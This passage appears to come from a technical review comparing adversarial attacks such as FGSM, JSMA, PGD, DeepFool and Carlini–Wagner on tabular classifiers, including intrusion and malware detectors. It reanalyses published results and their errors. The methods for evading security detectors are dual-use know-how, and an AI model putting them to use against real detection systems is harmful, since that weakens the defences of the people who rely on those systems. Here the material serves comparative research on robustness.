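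### JSMA and FGSM on the same network records

*Adversarial Machine Learning: A Comparative Study on Contemporary Intrusion Detection Datasets* (Pacheco and Sun, 2021) summarises the early results. In 2017, Rigaki and Elragal ran FGSM and JSMA on NSL-KDD, a widely used dataset whose traffic dates from 1998. FGSM changed all the features and JSMA about 6% of them. The altered records lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier by 27% and of a random forest by 18%. In 2018, Wang added DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the misclassified record at the smallest L2 distance. FGSM did the most damage and Carlini–Wagner the least, but the summary doesn't give the sizes of the changes, so this ranking doesn't show which attack needed the smallest one.

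Pacheco and Sun attacked neural networks trained on two newer datasets, with every column scaled to between 0 and 1. UNSW-NB15 has ten classes of traffic and 206 columns after one-hot encoding. Bot-IoT, which covers traffic from connected devices, has five classes and 65 columns.

| Data | Attack | Columns changed per record | Accuracy before and after | Time to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | JSMA | 22 | 0.72 → 0.38 | 9 min 34 s |
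| UNSW-NB15 | FGSM | 162 | 0.72 → 0.39 | 5 s |
| UNSW-NB15 | Carlini–Wagner | 133 | 0.72 → 0.21 | 51 min 24 s |
| Bot-IoT | JSMA | 28 | 0.94 → 0.48 | 16 min 5 s |
| Bot-IoT | FGSM | 34 | 0.90 → 0.37 | 33 s |
| Bot-IoT | Carlini–Wagner | 42 | 0.90 → 0.43 | 2 h 14 min |

On UNSW-NB15, JSMA and FGSM reduced the classifier's performance equally, but FGSM changed seven times as many columns, so JSMA was clearly more efficient under L0. On Bot-IoT, JSMA's advantage was small. The average number of columns changed was calculated over the whole altered test set, including records on which JSMA failed. Those records may have raised JSMA's average, because it keeps changing more features until it succeeds or reaches its cap. FGSM left some columns unchanged, probably because clipping stops a one-hot column at 0 from going lower.

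Pacheco and Sun do not report how far each attack moved the columns, and the results under the other norms depend on this. If FGSM moved its 162 columns by 0.3 each, its change would have an L2 length of 3.8. JSMA's would be 4.7 if it moved each of its 22 columns across the whole range, but only 1.4 if it moved each by 0.3. Either attack could therefore have made the smaller L2 change with the same number of changed columns.

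*A Deeper Analysis of Adversarial Examples in Intrusion Detection* tested FGSM and JSMA on a neural network that separates hostile from normal traffic in NSL-KDD, which has about 120 columns after encoding. FGSM changed every column by 0.1, and JSMA changed the columns it selected in steps of 0.1. Under both attacks, the share of hostile records that the network recognised fell from 75.11% to 24.88%.

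These two percentages add up to almost exactly 100, which suggests that both attacks reversed nearly every prediction. The experiment used ART, whose FGSM by default tends to turn a hostile record that the network had missed into one it catches. If that happened here, both attacks succeeded on practically every record that the network had originally classified correctly, and we can compare the sizes of their changes at the same success rate.

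FGSM's changes have an L1 size of 12 and an L2 length of 1.1. JSMA changed 2.08 columns on average and never more than four, and it moved none of them by more than 0.5, so even on the hardest record its L1 size was at most 2 and its L2 length at most 1.0. The paper reports an average Euclidean distance of about 0.07 for JSMA. This is probably the squared length, because a single step of 0.1 in one column is longer than that. If so, the average length was at most 0.26, about a quarter of FGSM's. Under L∞, FGSM's changes are smaller than JSMA's, since FGSM moved no column by more than 0.1, the smallest change JSMA can make to a column.

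FGSM ran at a preset ε, so a smaller ε might have been enough. But it would have had to succeed at an ε of 0.024 to match an L2 length of 0.26.

Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019) report all four norms in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*. They attacked Kitsune, a detector that learns to reconstruct the statistics of normal traffic and raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is too large. They altered 1,000 normal records until Kitsune classed them as hostile, so each success was a false alarm. They chose each attack's settings by random search, and all four attacks succeeded on every record. The elastic net attack in the table is Carlini–Wagner with an added L1 penalty that favours changing few features.

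| Attack | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100 | 108 | 10.8 | 1.08 |
| JSMA | 2.33 | 10.73 | 6.97 | 4.87 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100 | 7.44 | 3.61 | 3.49 |
| Elastic net | 1.21 | 4.94 | 4.64 | 4.49 |

The paper lists FGSM's L∞ size as 1.8, which looks like a misprint for 1.08. If 100 features change equally by a total of 108, each changes by 1.08, which also gives the published L2 length of 10.8.

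JSMA's change was a tenth the size of FGSM's in L1 and 35% shorter in L2, but 4.5 times as large in L∞. The linear theory predicts this pattern when a few features have most of the weight. The Carlini–Wagner result is more direct evidence that they do. Its perturbations had an average L2 length of 3.61, and the largest single change averaged 3.49, so the short way across Kitsune's boundary is to change almost only one feature. FGSM's change was three times as long, a waste ratio within the range of 1 to 10 possible under the theory with 100 features.

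JSMA also moved the records further than necessary, with an L2 length almost twice that of Carlini–Wagner. Its figures look like those of the version that changes features in pairs, since moving two features by 4.9 each gives an L1 size of 9.8 and an L2 length of 6.9, close to the published averages. Elastic net usually needed to move only one feature, by about 4.5, so the second feature in JSMA's pair seems to have contributed little. After further tuning, elastic net changed 1.09 features on average, with an L1 size of 3.86.

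None of these changes is small. Kitsune scales each feature by its range in the training data, so FGSM moved every feature by more than its whole normal range. FGSM's change may also be larger than most records needed. If Clements and colleagues used one ε for all 1,000 records, it had to be large enough for the record that was hardest to attack, whereas JSMA stops separately on each record.

In a second test, apparently on hostile records, FGSM succeeded in 4% of attempts, JSMA in none and Carlini–Wagner in all. The average L2 length of the change was 7.79 for FGSM and 8.50 for Carlini–Wagner, but FGSM's lower figure is weak evidence of efficiency because 96% of its attempts failed.

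### When PGD cannot use its budget

Sign-PGD should do at least as well as FGSM within the same L∞ budget, because it can correct its direction as it goes. Rajhans and Khawarey found the opposite. They attacked small neural networks trained on UNSW-NB15 and on a dataset of phishing web pages, and compared the attacks by a robustness index, which is the model's average accuracy over all budgets from zero to the largest:

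RI = (1/ε_max) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max

The integral for the index was estimated from ten evenly spaced budgets up to 0.30 standard deviations. An attack that changes no predictions gives an index equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a lower index. In the main experiment, PGD took ten steps of 0.01. The index on UNSW-NB15 was 0.692 under FGSM and 0.733 under PGD. On the phishing data, it was 0.610 under FGSM and 0.725 under PGD.

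The index is closely related to perturbation efficiency. If an attack that works on a record at one budget also works at every larger one, Acc(ε) is the share of records that need a budget above ε, and the area under the accuracy curve is the average smallest successful budget. In this average, a record that the model already gets wrong counts as 0, and one on which the attack fails at every tested budget counts as 0.30. Multiplying the index by 0.30 gives this average in standard deviations.

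Rajhans and Khawarey repeated PGD with five step sizes, always taking ten steps, to find out why it did worse. The next table gives their results for UNSW-NB15, with the average budget calculated from the index.

| Attack | Furthest that the steps can move a feature | Robustness index | Average smallest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 | 0.214 |
| PGD, steps of 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 | 0.233 |
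| PGD, steps of 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 | 0.228 |
| PGD, steps of 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 | 0.217 |
| PGD, steps of 0.05 | 0.50, cut to 0.30 | 0.679 | 0.204 |
| PGD, steps of 0.10 | 1.00, cut to 0.30 | 0.674 | 0.202 |

The second column explains the result. Each step moves a feature by at most α, so k steps can use the whole budget only if kα ≥ ε. Ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10. If PGD starts from the original record, it therefore makes the same change at every budget above 0.10 as it does at 0.10. FGSM's change keeps growing with the budget, so at ε = 0.30 the experiment compares an FGSM change of 0.30 with a PGD change of at most 0.10.

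PGD did worse than FGSM with step sizes of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which are too small for it to reach the largest budget. It beat FGSM with steps of 0.05 and 0.10, which are large enough to reach every budget in the experiment.

Rajhans and Khawarey give a different explanation, but the arithmetic contradicts it. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, not the 0.30 they use to explain why PGD recovers its strength at the largest budget. They also write that the projection keeps PGD from reaching the limit at small budgets, but at a budget of 0.033, four steps in the same direction are enough to reach it. The projection then holds the feature at the limit, where FGSM also puts it. They describe the problem as specific to standardised tables, but the rule applies in any units, including pixel values.

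Their advice to set α to ε divided by the number of steps only just satisfies the rule. With ten steps of ε/10, a feature reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign reverses for a single step, the feature changes by at most 0.8ε. Somewhat larger steps are better on a curved model, and Mądry and colleagues used them on handwritten digits.

Once PGD could use the whole budget, the average budget it needed was about 5% smaller than FGSM's. The difference is probably larger among the records that the attacks could get misclassified, because records that the model already got wrong and records that survived every budget count equally for both attacks. PGD also needed the smaller change on the loan data. Small differences in the index may not be reliable, because each value comes from a single run and the highest, 0.776, is slightly above the network's reported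 accuracy without any attack, 0.774.

PGD runs with smaller step sizes caused fewer records to be misclassified, but they also changed the records less than the stated budget suggests, so they do not show that PGD is inefficient. Comparing efficiency would require the sizes of the changes that PGD actually made.

The index can also be misleading when an attack has no useful gradient to follow. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked XGBoost with ZOO, which estimates the gradient from small changes to the input. On the phishing data, the index was 0.980, almost the same as the model's ordinary accuracy of 0.981. Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, lowered the index to 0.362.

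### Computing the change on a network and trying it on a forest

To use FGSM or PGD against trees, an attacker has to compute the change on a substitute model. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* reports such an attack on a random forest that classifies Windows programs as harmless or malicious using 30 standardised features. The programs came from EMBER2018, a public malware dataset, and the substitute was a small neural network trained on the forest's own predictions. FGSM fooled the forest more often than PGD at every budget, but its changes were larger in L2 norm.

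PGD's changes were probably shorter than FGSM's because the gradient of some features changed sign between steps, so those features moved back and ended inside the limit. Steps that were too small cannot be the cause, since PGD took ten steps of ε/4, enough to move a feature by two and a half times the budget. PGD's changes were 84% as long as FGSM's at the smallest budget and 77% as long at the largest, as one would expect if the network's curvature matters more over longer distances.

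At the same ε, FGSM makes a change with a greater L2 length than PGD does, and some of its success may come from this. The published ratios allow a fairer comparison. If FGSM moves all 30 features by ε, its L2 length is ε√30, and multiplying this by the ratio gives PGD's length. Interpolating between the budgets in the paper then gives an estimate of FGSM's success rate at that length.

| Budget ε | PGD's L2 length | PGD success | FGSM success at the same ε | FGSM success at PGD's length (estimate) |
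|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.09 | 19.7% | 23.2% | 21.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.13 | 24.4% | 28.6% | 25.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 27.8% | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| 0.075 | 0.32 | 32.5% | 38.9% | 34.6% |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 36.2% | 45.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.15 | 0.64 | 43.7% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.84 | 45.2% | 52.7% | 52.9% |

FGSM still leads when the attacks' changes are equally long, but for budgets up to 0.15 its lead shrinks from 3.5–9.2 percentage points to 1.0–4.1. With 1,195 test programs, each success rate has a margin of error of two to three points, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance. FGSM's success rate had already levelled off by the largest budget, so its lead does not shrink there.

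In the same table, PGD needed changes with an L2 length of 0.84 to fool the forest on 45.2% of the programs, while FGSM needed about 0.54. So although PGD's changes were shorter at each budget, FGSM was more efficient in this experiment, even under L2.

The success rates count every program that the forest misclassifies, including the 11.8% it got wrong before any attack. At the smallest budget, 0.01, the rates were 18.9% for FGSM and 16.0% for PGD. Subtracting the original errors leaves 7.1 and 4.2 percentage points. The gap is 2.9 points either way, but after the subtraction FGSM's rate is 69% higher than PGD's instead of 18% higher.

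The paper attributes FGSM's success to overfitting by PGD, which adapts its change too closely to the substitute network, so the change works less well on the forest. If so, PGD should do better than FGSM on the substitute itself. The paper's tables omit those success rates but give a transferability score, which is the success rate on the forest divided by the rate on the substitute. The scores imply a rate of about 66% on the substitute for both attacks at every budget from 0.01 to 0.20. A constant rate is hard to believe when the budget increases twentyfold, and the paper says that success on the substitute rose with the budget. The experimenters may have divided by the same number throughout. Either way, the scores provide no evidence of overfitting.

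Another possible explanation is that each split in a tree compares one feature with a threshold, so a change matters only if it moves a feature across the threshold. FGSM moves every feature by the full budget, whereas PGD moves some by less. The substitute network was also a poor copy of the forest, with an accuracy of 74.0% against 88.2%. The features that mattered most to the network may therefore not have mattered most to the forest, and an attacker who doesn't know which features matter has some reason to move them all.

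Pacheco and Sun also computed their changes on a neural network and tried them on other classifiers, and their random forest results fit this explanation. On UNSW-NB15, FGSM's changes lowered the forest's accuracy by 30 points and JSMA's by only 1, although the two attacks had done equal damage to the network. On Bot-IoT, FGSM's changes lowered the forest's accuracy by 52 points and JSMA's by 13. Concentrating the change on a few features seems risky when the attacker has to guess which ones the target relies on. Neither experiment tested this directly, for example by measuring how many of the forest's thresholds each change crossed.

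### Taking the attacks apart

Comparing complete attacks does not show which of their parts makes the difference. PGD, JSMA and DeepFool differ in several ways at once, including the loss they use and the way they choose features. Sheatsley and colleagues treated each of these as a separate choice and tested all the combinations:

- The loss could be the usual training loss, one of two losses based on differences between logits, or simply the logit of the correct class.
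- The saliency map could be JSMA's, one based on DeepFool's formula, or none.
- The step could be a sign step, a gradient step or a step in the single feature with the largest entry.
- A random start could be on or off.
- A change of variables, which rewrites the record so that no feature can leave its valid range, could also be on or off.
- The optimiser, which sets the length of each step and how it builds on earlier ones, could be plain gradient descent or one of three alternatives, among them Adam, a popular method for training networks.

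This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, eight of which were already known. They include PGD but not single-step FGSM, so the results cannot show which of those two is more efficient.

Four of the seven datasets were tables with 41 to 58 features before encoding: NSL-KDD, UNSW-NB15, a set of phishing pages and a set of malware records taken from computer memory. The other three were image datasets. Sheatsley and colleagues scored each attack by the size of its change plus its weighted computing time, with weights from 0 to 2. They measured size using L0, L2 and L∞.

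For each budget, they then took the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks achieved, and these points form a curve. An attack's score is the area between this curve and the attack's own, so a smaller area is better. Like the robustness index, the score covers the whole range of budgets, but it compares each attack with the best one in the set at each budget. No single attack was the best at every budget.

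#### Did saliency maps help?

Sheatsley and colleagues compared the options for each part of an attack under many conditions, such as a given dataset or measure of cost. The choice of saliency map made a statistically significant difference in 187 of these comparisons, and using no map did better in 131 of them (70%).

This finding is not evidence against changing only the most salient features. Without a saliency map, the single-feature step still picks the feature with the largest gradient. JSMA's map adds a filter that scores a feature zero unless changing it moves the model's outputs for the correct class and the other classes in opposite directions. This filter can exclude a feature that would have helped the attack. When combined with a sign step, it leaves the excluded features unchanged, so the attack changes fewer features than PGD would.

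Some of the saliency maps' disadvantage may also come from computing time rather than the size of the change, because they need the full Jacobian and most of the measures included time. The 187 comparisons include both image and tabular data, so 70% is not an estimate for tabular data alone.

Even on a single dataset, the ranking of JSMA's and DeepFool's maps can depend on how attacks are scored. On handwritten digits, DeepFool's map almost always needed fewer pixels than JSMA's to push accuracy below 1%. But when Sheatsley and colleagues scored attacks by the area over all budgets, they concluded that JSMA's map was likely to do better than DeepFool's under L0. The two measures can disagree because an attack may need only small changes for most records but very large ones for the last few.

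#### Which step works best, and under which norm

Sign steps won 163 of the 205 significant comparisons between types of step, single-feature steps won 34, and gradient steps won only 8. Sign steps also beat gradient steps in 21 of 42 comparisons where the score used L2 distance. This is surprising because the gradient step is the shortest possible under L2 on a linear model. The result must therefore come from the curvature of the networks, the settings of the attacks, or the inclusion of computing time in the score. Sheatsley and colleagues take it to mean that an attack does not always need to follow the exact size of each gradient entry.

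The other choices had clearer effects. The change of variables made attacks worse in all 86 of its significant comparisons, and Adam was the best optimiser in about half of 503 comparisons. Most of the results also held for models trained to resist PGD, but this training changed an option's share of wins by at least 10 percentage points in 334 of the 1,690 comparisons.

The ranking of the 576 attacks depended heavily on the norm. Attacks that ranked high under L0 often ranked low under L∞, and vice versa. Within one norm, the rankings were more stable across datasets. Under L∞, the order of the attacks was almost the same on NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and under L0 it was similar across most of the datasets. However, the rankings on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, bore little relation to those on any other dataset under any norm.

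## Benchmarks across many tabular datasets

The loan and intrusion experiments covered only a few datasets each, and the ranking of the attacks changed with the data, the norm and the settings. *TabAttackBench* runs the same attacks with the same settings on all 44 combinations of eleven datasets and four models. It includes FGSM and PGD but not JSMA. DeepFool, an attack that searches for a minimum change, made smaller changes than FGSM in all 44 combinations, but much of the difference comes from the budget set for FGSM.

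### Five attacks on eleven tables

*TabAttackBench* grew out of the same group's 2024 study of five attacks, in which He and colleagues proposed seven properties that make a change to a table hard to notice. The benchmark keeps only the four that can be calculated from the data alone: the distance from the original record, the number of features changed, whether the altered record is a statistical outlier, and how far the attack moves features that normally vary little. The other three require knowledge of what the features mean, such as which of them cannot change. The 2024 study found that the more effective attacks tended to make more noticeable changes.

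Eight of the eleven tables are purely numerical, with 5 to 50 features. They include data on particle collisions (Higgs and MiniBooNE), software defects (jm1), wine quality and speech sounds (phoneme). The other three also have categorical features: the Adult census data, the COMPAS criminal justice records and a table of electricity prices. The models are a logistic regression, a small neural network and two transformers, TabTransformer and FTTransformer.

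Three of the attacks, FGSM, the Basic Iterative Method (BIM) and PGD, take steps based on the sign of the gradient. BIM and PGD both take ten steps of ε/10, but BIM starts from the original record and PGD from a random point, so comparing the two shows the effect of the random start.

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the shortest successful change in L2. DeepFool here takes up to 50 steps towards the estimated boundary and then overshoots by 2% to make sure that it has crossed. Carlini–Wagner minimises a sum of two terms:

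‖δ‖ + c · g(x + δ)

The second term, g, measures how far the correct class's logit exceeds the highest of the others, and it falls to zero once the model misclassifies the record. A larger c puts more weight on misclassification and less on keeping the change small, so too small a c may leave the prediction unchanged. The attack therefore searches for a suitable c, here by trying ten values.

He and colleagues published the journal version in *Expert Systems With Applications*. Unlike their preprint, it lists the results for every combination, with ε set to 0.3 for the sign attacks. Some of these results are inconsistent with the paper's text.

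### Similar success rates for FGSM, BIM and PGD

He et al. describe the success curves of the three sign attacks as nearly identical on Higgs, phoneme, MiniBooNE and a table of house prices. For each of the 44 combinations, they also report the budget at which each attack's success rate levels off. This budget is the same for FGSM and PGD in 32 combinations, higher for PGD in ten and lower in two.

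The agreement is partly due to the wide spacing of the budgets, which jump from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 1. At a single budget the attacks can differ a lot. Recomputing the gradient clearly helped against FTTransformer trained on the phoneme data, where at ε = 0.3 FGSM succeeded on 55.8% of records, BIM on 81.3% and PGD on 79.6%.

On the logistic regressions, FGSM and BIM have the same success rate and the same L2 distance on all eleven tables, as the linear theory predicts. PGD has a lower success rate than FGSM on five of them. The largest gap is on phoneme, where PGD succeeds on 54.5% of records and FGSM on 66.1%. The gap comes from PGD's random start. If a feature starts at the wrong end of its allowed interval, ten steps of ε/10 only bring it back to its original value. PGD therefore appears to need a larger budget on some of these linear models because of its step size.

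BIM's success rate on FTTransformer unexpectedly fell at large budgets. On MiniBooNE it dropped from 100% to about 40%. He et al. attribute this to steps that overshoot, and the drop disappeared when they cut the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubled the number of steps to 20. (A step size of 0.2 does not match the ε/10 in the paper's list of settings, unless it is a share of the budget.) In the preprint, they also suggested that the record might cross the decision boundary and come back, but the journal version leaves out this explanation.

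Whichever explanation is right, an experimenter measuring how small a change BIM needs should keep the smallest successful change found for each record and not assume that the attack also succeeds at every larger budget.

### Why PGD changes half of the one-hot columns

On the three datasets with categorical features, FGSM and BIM change almost none of the one-hot columns when they attack a neural network or a transformer, while PGD changes about half. The difference more likely comes from PGD's random start than from its projection, which He and colleagues suggest suits the discrete one-hot columns. BIM also clips its changes to the allowed region, yet it changes almost none of these columns.

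Suppose a one-hot column holds 0 and has a gradient of zero. The random start adds a number drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. Half the time the number is negative, and clipping to the range from 0 to 1 returns the column to 0. Otherwise, the column stays at a value between 0 and ε. A column that holds 1 behaves the same way in reverse. So half of these columns change, and the average squared change per column is ½ × ε²/3, or ε²/6.

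At ε = 0.3, Adult's 99 one-hot columns add 99 × 0.09/6 = 1.485 to the squared L2 length. The numerical features add about 0.40, judging by BIM's distance on the neural network. The total of 1.885 gives an L2 length of 1.37, compared with PGD's published distance of 1.33. The next table repeats the calculation for all three datasets, with ranges that cover the neural network and the two transformers.

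| Data | Columns changed, predicted | Columns changed, published | L2, predicted | L2, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 52.9% | 51.8–53.0% | 1.36–1.37 | 1.33–1.36 |
| COMPAS | 56.9% | 54.6–56.7% | 1.05–1.11 | 1.06–1.09 |
| Electricity | 75.0% | 74.9–75.2% | 0.62–0.77 | 0.62–0.71 |

The match is close enough to confirm the prediction. The prediction assumes that the gradients of the one-hot columns are exactly zero, and FGSM's results support that assumption. If the gradients were not zero, FGSM would change about half of the one-hot columns, and clipping would leave the rest unchanged. It does change about half on the logistic regressions, but almost none on the other models. Gaussian noise, which He and colleagues include as a baseline, also changes about 52% of Adult's columns.

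PGD's changes to the categorical features are therefore mostly leftover noise. On Adult, they make PGD's perturbations look about twice as large as BIM's in L2 and about ten times as large in L0. They don't reflect how much change the gradient steps need, so BIM is the better guide to sign-PGD on these tables.

The same noise distorts the benchmark's measure of sensitivity, which is supposed to be the sum of the changes to the numerical features, in standard deviations. The published values appear instead to be averages over the changed columns. For the neural network trained on Adult, they are 1.04 for FGSM and 0.097 for PGD, but FGSM changed an average of 5.2 columns and PGD changed 54.4. Multiplying each value by the number of changed columns gives nearly equal totals, 5.4 for FGSM and 5.3 for PGD. PGD's published value is lower only because its random start altered so many columns that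 don't count towards the sum.

### Distances that a budget of 0.3 does not allow

According to its text, the journal version compares distances at a standard budget of 0.3 for FGSM, BIM and PGD, but it reports an L2 distance of 4.42 for PGD on Adult. That is impossible at this budget, because moving all 105 of Adult's columns by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of only 0.3 × √105 = 3.07.

The appendix resolves the contradiction, because the distances in the text fit the budgets at which each attack's success rate levels off, not the standard budget. He and colleagues attribute the 4.42 to the logistic regression, but its success rate levels off at a budget of 0.3, and its distance in the appendix is 1.95. The preprint must be right in attributing the 4.42 to the neural network, for which the budget is 1. At ε = 1, the random start alone would change Adult's one-hot columns by an L2 distance of √(99/6)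 ≈ 4.06, so most of the largest distance in the benchmark is noise.

Other large differences between attacks have the same cause. On FTTransformer trained on the breast cancer data, PGD's distance is 2.11 with a budget of 1, and BIM's is 0.34 with a budget of 0.1. The text presents this sixfold gap as a difference between the two algorithms, but when both have a budget of 0.3, the distances are 0.89 and 0.57.

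With equal budgets on numerical data, PGD makes shorter changes on average than FGSM in all 32 combinations, although the preprint concludes that PGD often makes the longest changes of the three sign attacks. In 21 of the combinations, PGD also succeeds at least as often. This favours PGD under L2, but by less than it seems. Some features start at the wrong end of the interval and never reach the limit, which shortens the change without reducing success if the budget was larger than necessary.

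### Success levels off long after most records have fallen

The standard budget and the budget at which the success curve levels off are both too large to reveal minimum changes. The curve levels off when the attack has fooled nearly every record it can, so the hardest records to fool determine the budget. FGSM then applies that budget to the easier records too.

The logistic regression for Higgs shows how much this matters. FGSM and DeepFool both reach a success rate of 100%, with average L2 distances of 1.29 and 0.014. The second average includes the 36% of records that the model already gets wrong, which DeepFool leaves alone. Without them it is about 0.023, so FGSM's change is 57 times as long as DeepFool's. But on a linear model with 28 features, an even change can be at most √28, or 5.3, times as long as the shortest one. FGSM's changes must therefore have been about ten times longer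 than FGSM itself needed, or more. (This ignores the limits on the features' ranges, which matter little for such small changes.)

On Adult, FGSM's distance is 1.96 on the logistic regression and 0.63 on the neural network. FGSM moves each column it changes by a preset amount, and the distance is longer on the logistic regression because it changes about 45 columns there and 5 on the network. He and colleagues instead attribute the large distances on logistic regressions to linear boundaries that require larger changes.

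The next table gives the success rate and the average L2 distance for five of the 44 combinations, with ε = 0.3 for the three sign attacks.

| Data and model | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, logistic regression | 100%, 1.29 | 100%, 1.29 | 100%, 1.24 | 100%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.06 |
| phoneme, logistic regression | 66.1%, 0.65 | 66.1%, 0.65 | 54.5%, 0.60 | 99.9%, 0.39 | 29.1%, 0.00 |
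| jm1, logistic regression | 95.7%, 0.69 | 95.7%, 0.69 | 95.0%, 0.69 | 34.4%, 0.23 | 19.3%, 0.00 |
| Adult, FTTransformer | 89.7%, 0.64 | 91.5%, 0.63 | 86.9%, 1.36 | 97.5%, 0.30 | 30.6%, 0.13 |
| Red wine, FTTransformer | 92.5%, 0.88 | 92.5%, 0.67 | 92.5%, 0.69 | 92.5%, 0.26 | 99.4%, 0.18 |

### DeepFool is shorter, but not sparser

DeepFool's average change is smaller than FGSM's in all 44 combinations, and in 37 of them DeepFool also succeeds at least as often. The phoneme logistic regression gives the fairest comparison. FGSM's budget there was too small to fool a third of the records, so an excessive budget cannot explain its larger changes. DeepFool fooled almost every record with an average distance of 0.39, or 0.55 excluding records that needed no change, compared with 0.65 for FGSM.

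These results conflict with the benchmark's summary, which says that the sign attacks succeed more often and that DeepFool needs much larger budgets on the wine data. The success curves plot all five attacks against ε, which limits the largest change to any one feature for FGSM, BIM and PGD but apparently limits the L2 length of the whole change for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. With the white wine data's 11 features, an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows an L2 length of up to 0.995, over three times what an L2 budget of 0.3 allows. On the logistic regression for white wine, FGSM succeeded on 98.3% of records with changes of L2 length 0.89, while DeepFool succeeded on all of them with changes of length 0.32.

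According to the main text, FGSM, BIM and PGD change 80–100% of the features on numerical data and DeepFool changes 17–80%, but the appendix gives 31–97% for DeepFool. Neither range shows that DeepFool selects the important features. On the phoneme neural network, DeepFool succeeded on every record and changed 78.72% of the features on average, which is also the model's accuracy. On the logistic regression for white wine, both figures are 67.45%. In both cases, DeepFool evidently changed every feature in the records that the model classified correctly and none in the records that it misclassified.

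The higher percentages in the appendix are expected in theory, because the shortest L2 change to a linear model's input that alters its prediction moves every feature with nonzero weight, some only slightly. The lower percentages in the main text probably come from a rule that ignores very small changes. For DeepFool on Higgs, where the changes are tiny, the main text gives 17–24% and the appendix gives 60–68%. For Carlini–Wagner on the jm1 logistic regression, the corresponding figures are 0% and 99.9%. An L0 figure means little unless the paper states how large a change must be to count.

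DeepFool also often failed on the jm1 logistic regression, succeeding on only 34.4% of records. FGSM succeeded on 95.7%, with an average L2 length of 0.69, so DeepFool missed small changes that would have worked. This is probably because many of jm1's features are already at their minimum values, a limit that DeepFool ignores when it calculates its step.

DeepFool does not always find the shortest change on curved models. On FTTransformer for red wine, Carlini–Wagner succeeded more often than DeepFool, with a change about 30% shorter. On the Higgs logistic regression, a linear model for which DeepFool's step is practically optimal, both attacks succeeded on every record, but Carlini–Wagner's average distance was four times DeepFool's. According to the preprint, Carlini–Wagner took only ten optimisation steps for each value of c, which was probably too few.

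### Short changes that rarely succeed

Carlini–Wagner has the smallest distances in much of the benchmark, often close to zero. On the jm1 logistic regression, its average distance is 0.0000 and its success rate is 19.25%, the same as the model's error rate before any attack. Carlini–Wagner changed no predictions, and its recorded successes are errors the model was already making.

The benchmark's averages make attacks that often fail look good, because they appear to include only the records that the model misclassifies after the attack. For example, BIM succeeded on 26 of 114 records against FTTransformer on the breast cancer data, and the reported share of outliers among its altered records is 0.9231, which matches 24 of 26. An attack that succeeds only on the easiest records is therefore averaged over those alone, while a stronger attack's average also includes harder ones.

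Perturbation efficiency avoids this problem because it fixes the success rate first. For the FTTransformer trained on Adult, Carlini–Wagner's average distance is 0.13 and DeepFool's is 0.30, but Carlini–Wagner succeeds on 30.6% of records and DeepFool on 97.5%. About 20 points of Carlini–Wagner's 30.6% are records the model misclassified before the attack. The change needed to fool half of the records can therefore be measured for DeepFool, but not for Carlini–Wagner with these settings.

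A few of the near-zero distances may result from how the model rounds its inputs. On FTTransformer for COMPAS, Carlini–Wagner raised the error rate from 31.4% to 50.7% with an average distance of 0.0000. The changes were too small to show at four decimal places, yet the appendix counts 99.8% of the columns as changed. The model may convert each one-hot column to a whole number by dropping the decimals, so that 0.99999 becomes 0 and the record loses its category. This would also explain why the one-hot columns have no gradient. If so, the attack exploited this rounding, and a system that accepts only whole categories would never receive such a record.

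He and colleagues also find that, across the combinations, DeepFool succeeds more often where its L2 distance is shorter, with a correlation of −0.54, and they read this as a sign that DeepFool is efficient. But the correlation reflects differences between the tables more than between the attacks. Some tables have records close to the decision boundary, so any minimum-norm attack on them needs a smaller change and succeeds more often. FGSM cannot show the same pattern, because its distance depends on the preset ε and the number of columns it changes.

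The combined imperceptibility score does not help rank the attacks by size. It is the harmonic mean of the L2 distance, the share of features changed, the outlier rate and the sensitivity, where lower is better. A harmonic mean stays low if any one of its parts is low, so an attack can score well with one good value and three bad ones. On the neural network trained on Adult, FGSM scores better than PGD mainly because it changes 5% of the features, while PGD's random start changes 52%.

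### FGSM and PGD on TabPFN

A better way to measure efficiency is to search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each record. *Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026) does this for TabPFN, a transformer trained once on a large collection of artificial tables. Given a new table, TabPFN takes the labelled and unlabelled records together as input and predicts the missing labels without further training.

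Like Cinà and colleagues, Scholten finds this budget by repeatedly halving an interval. A record the model already misclassifies gets a value of zero. Scholten's "robustness distribution" plots the share of records that need no more than a given budget, and is the same curve that defines perturbation efficiency under L∞. All features are numerical, so the one-hot problem does not arise.

On five artificial datasets, TabPFN withstood FGSM at moderate and large budgets better than logistic regression, support vector machines and ordinary neural networks did. Most of this advantage disappeared under PGD. FGSM therefore needs a noticeably larger change than PGD to fool TabPFN, because the gradient at the original record poorly predicts how the model's output changes further away. Classifiers were easier to fool on records with more features, as the linear theory predicts for L∞.

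On real data, even PGD can badly overestimate the change that TabPFN requires. On the Wisconsin breast cancer data, TabPFN seemed much more robust than the other models under both FGSM and PGD. Scholten then computed changes on a logistic regression and a support vector machine and tried them on TabPFN, and nearly all of them worked. Changes of that size were therefore enough, but FGSM and PGD did not find them using TabPFN's own gradient.

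The same thing happened on Spambase, a table of email statistics, and on sonar readings when larger changes were allowed, but results on radar data were mixed. A comparison of FGSM and PGD on TabPFN should therefore also include changes computed on a simpler model.

### What the benchmarks leave open about JSMA

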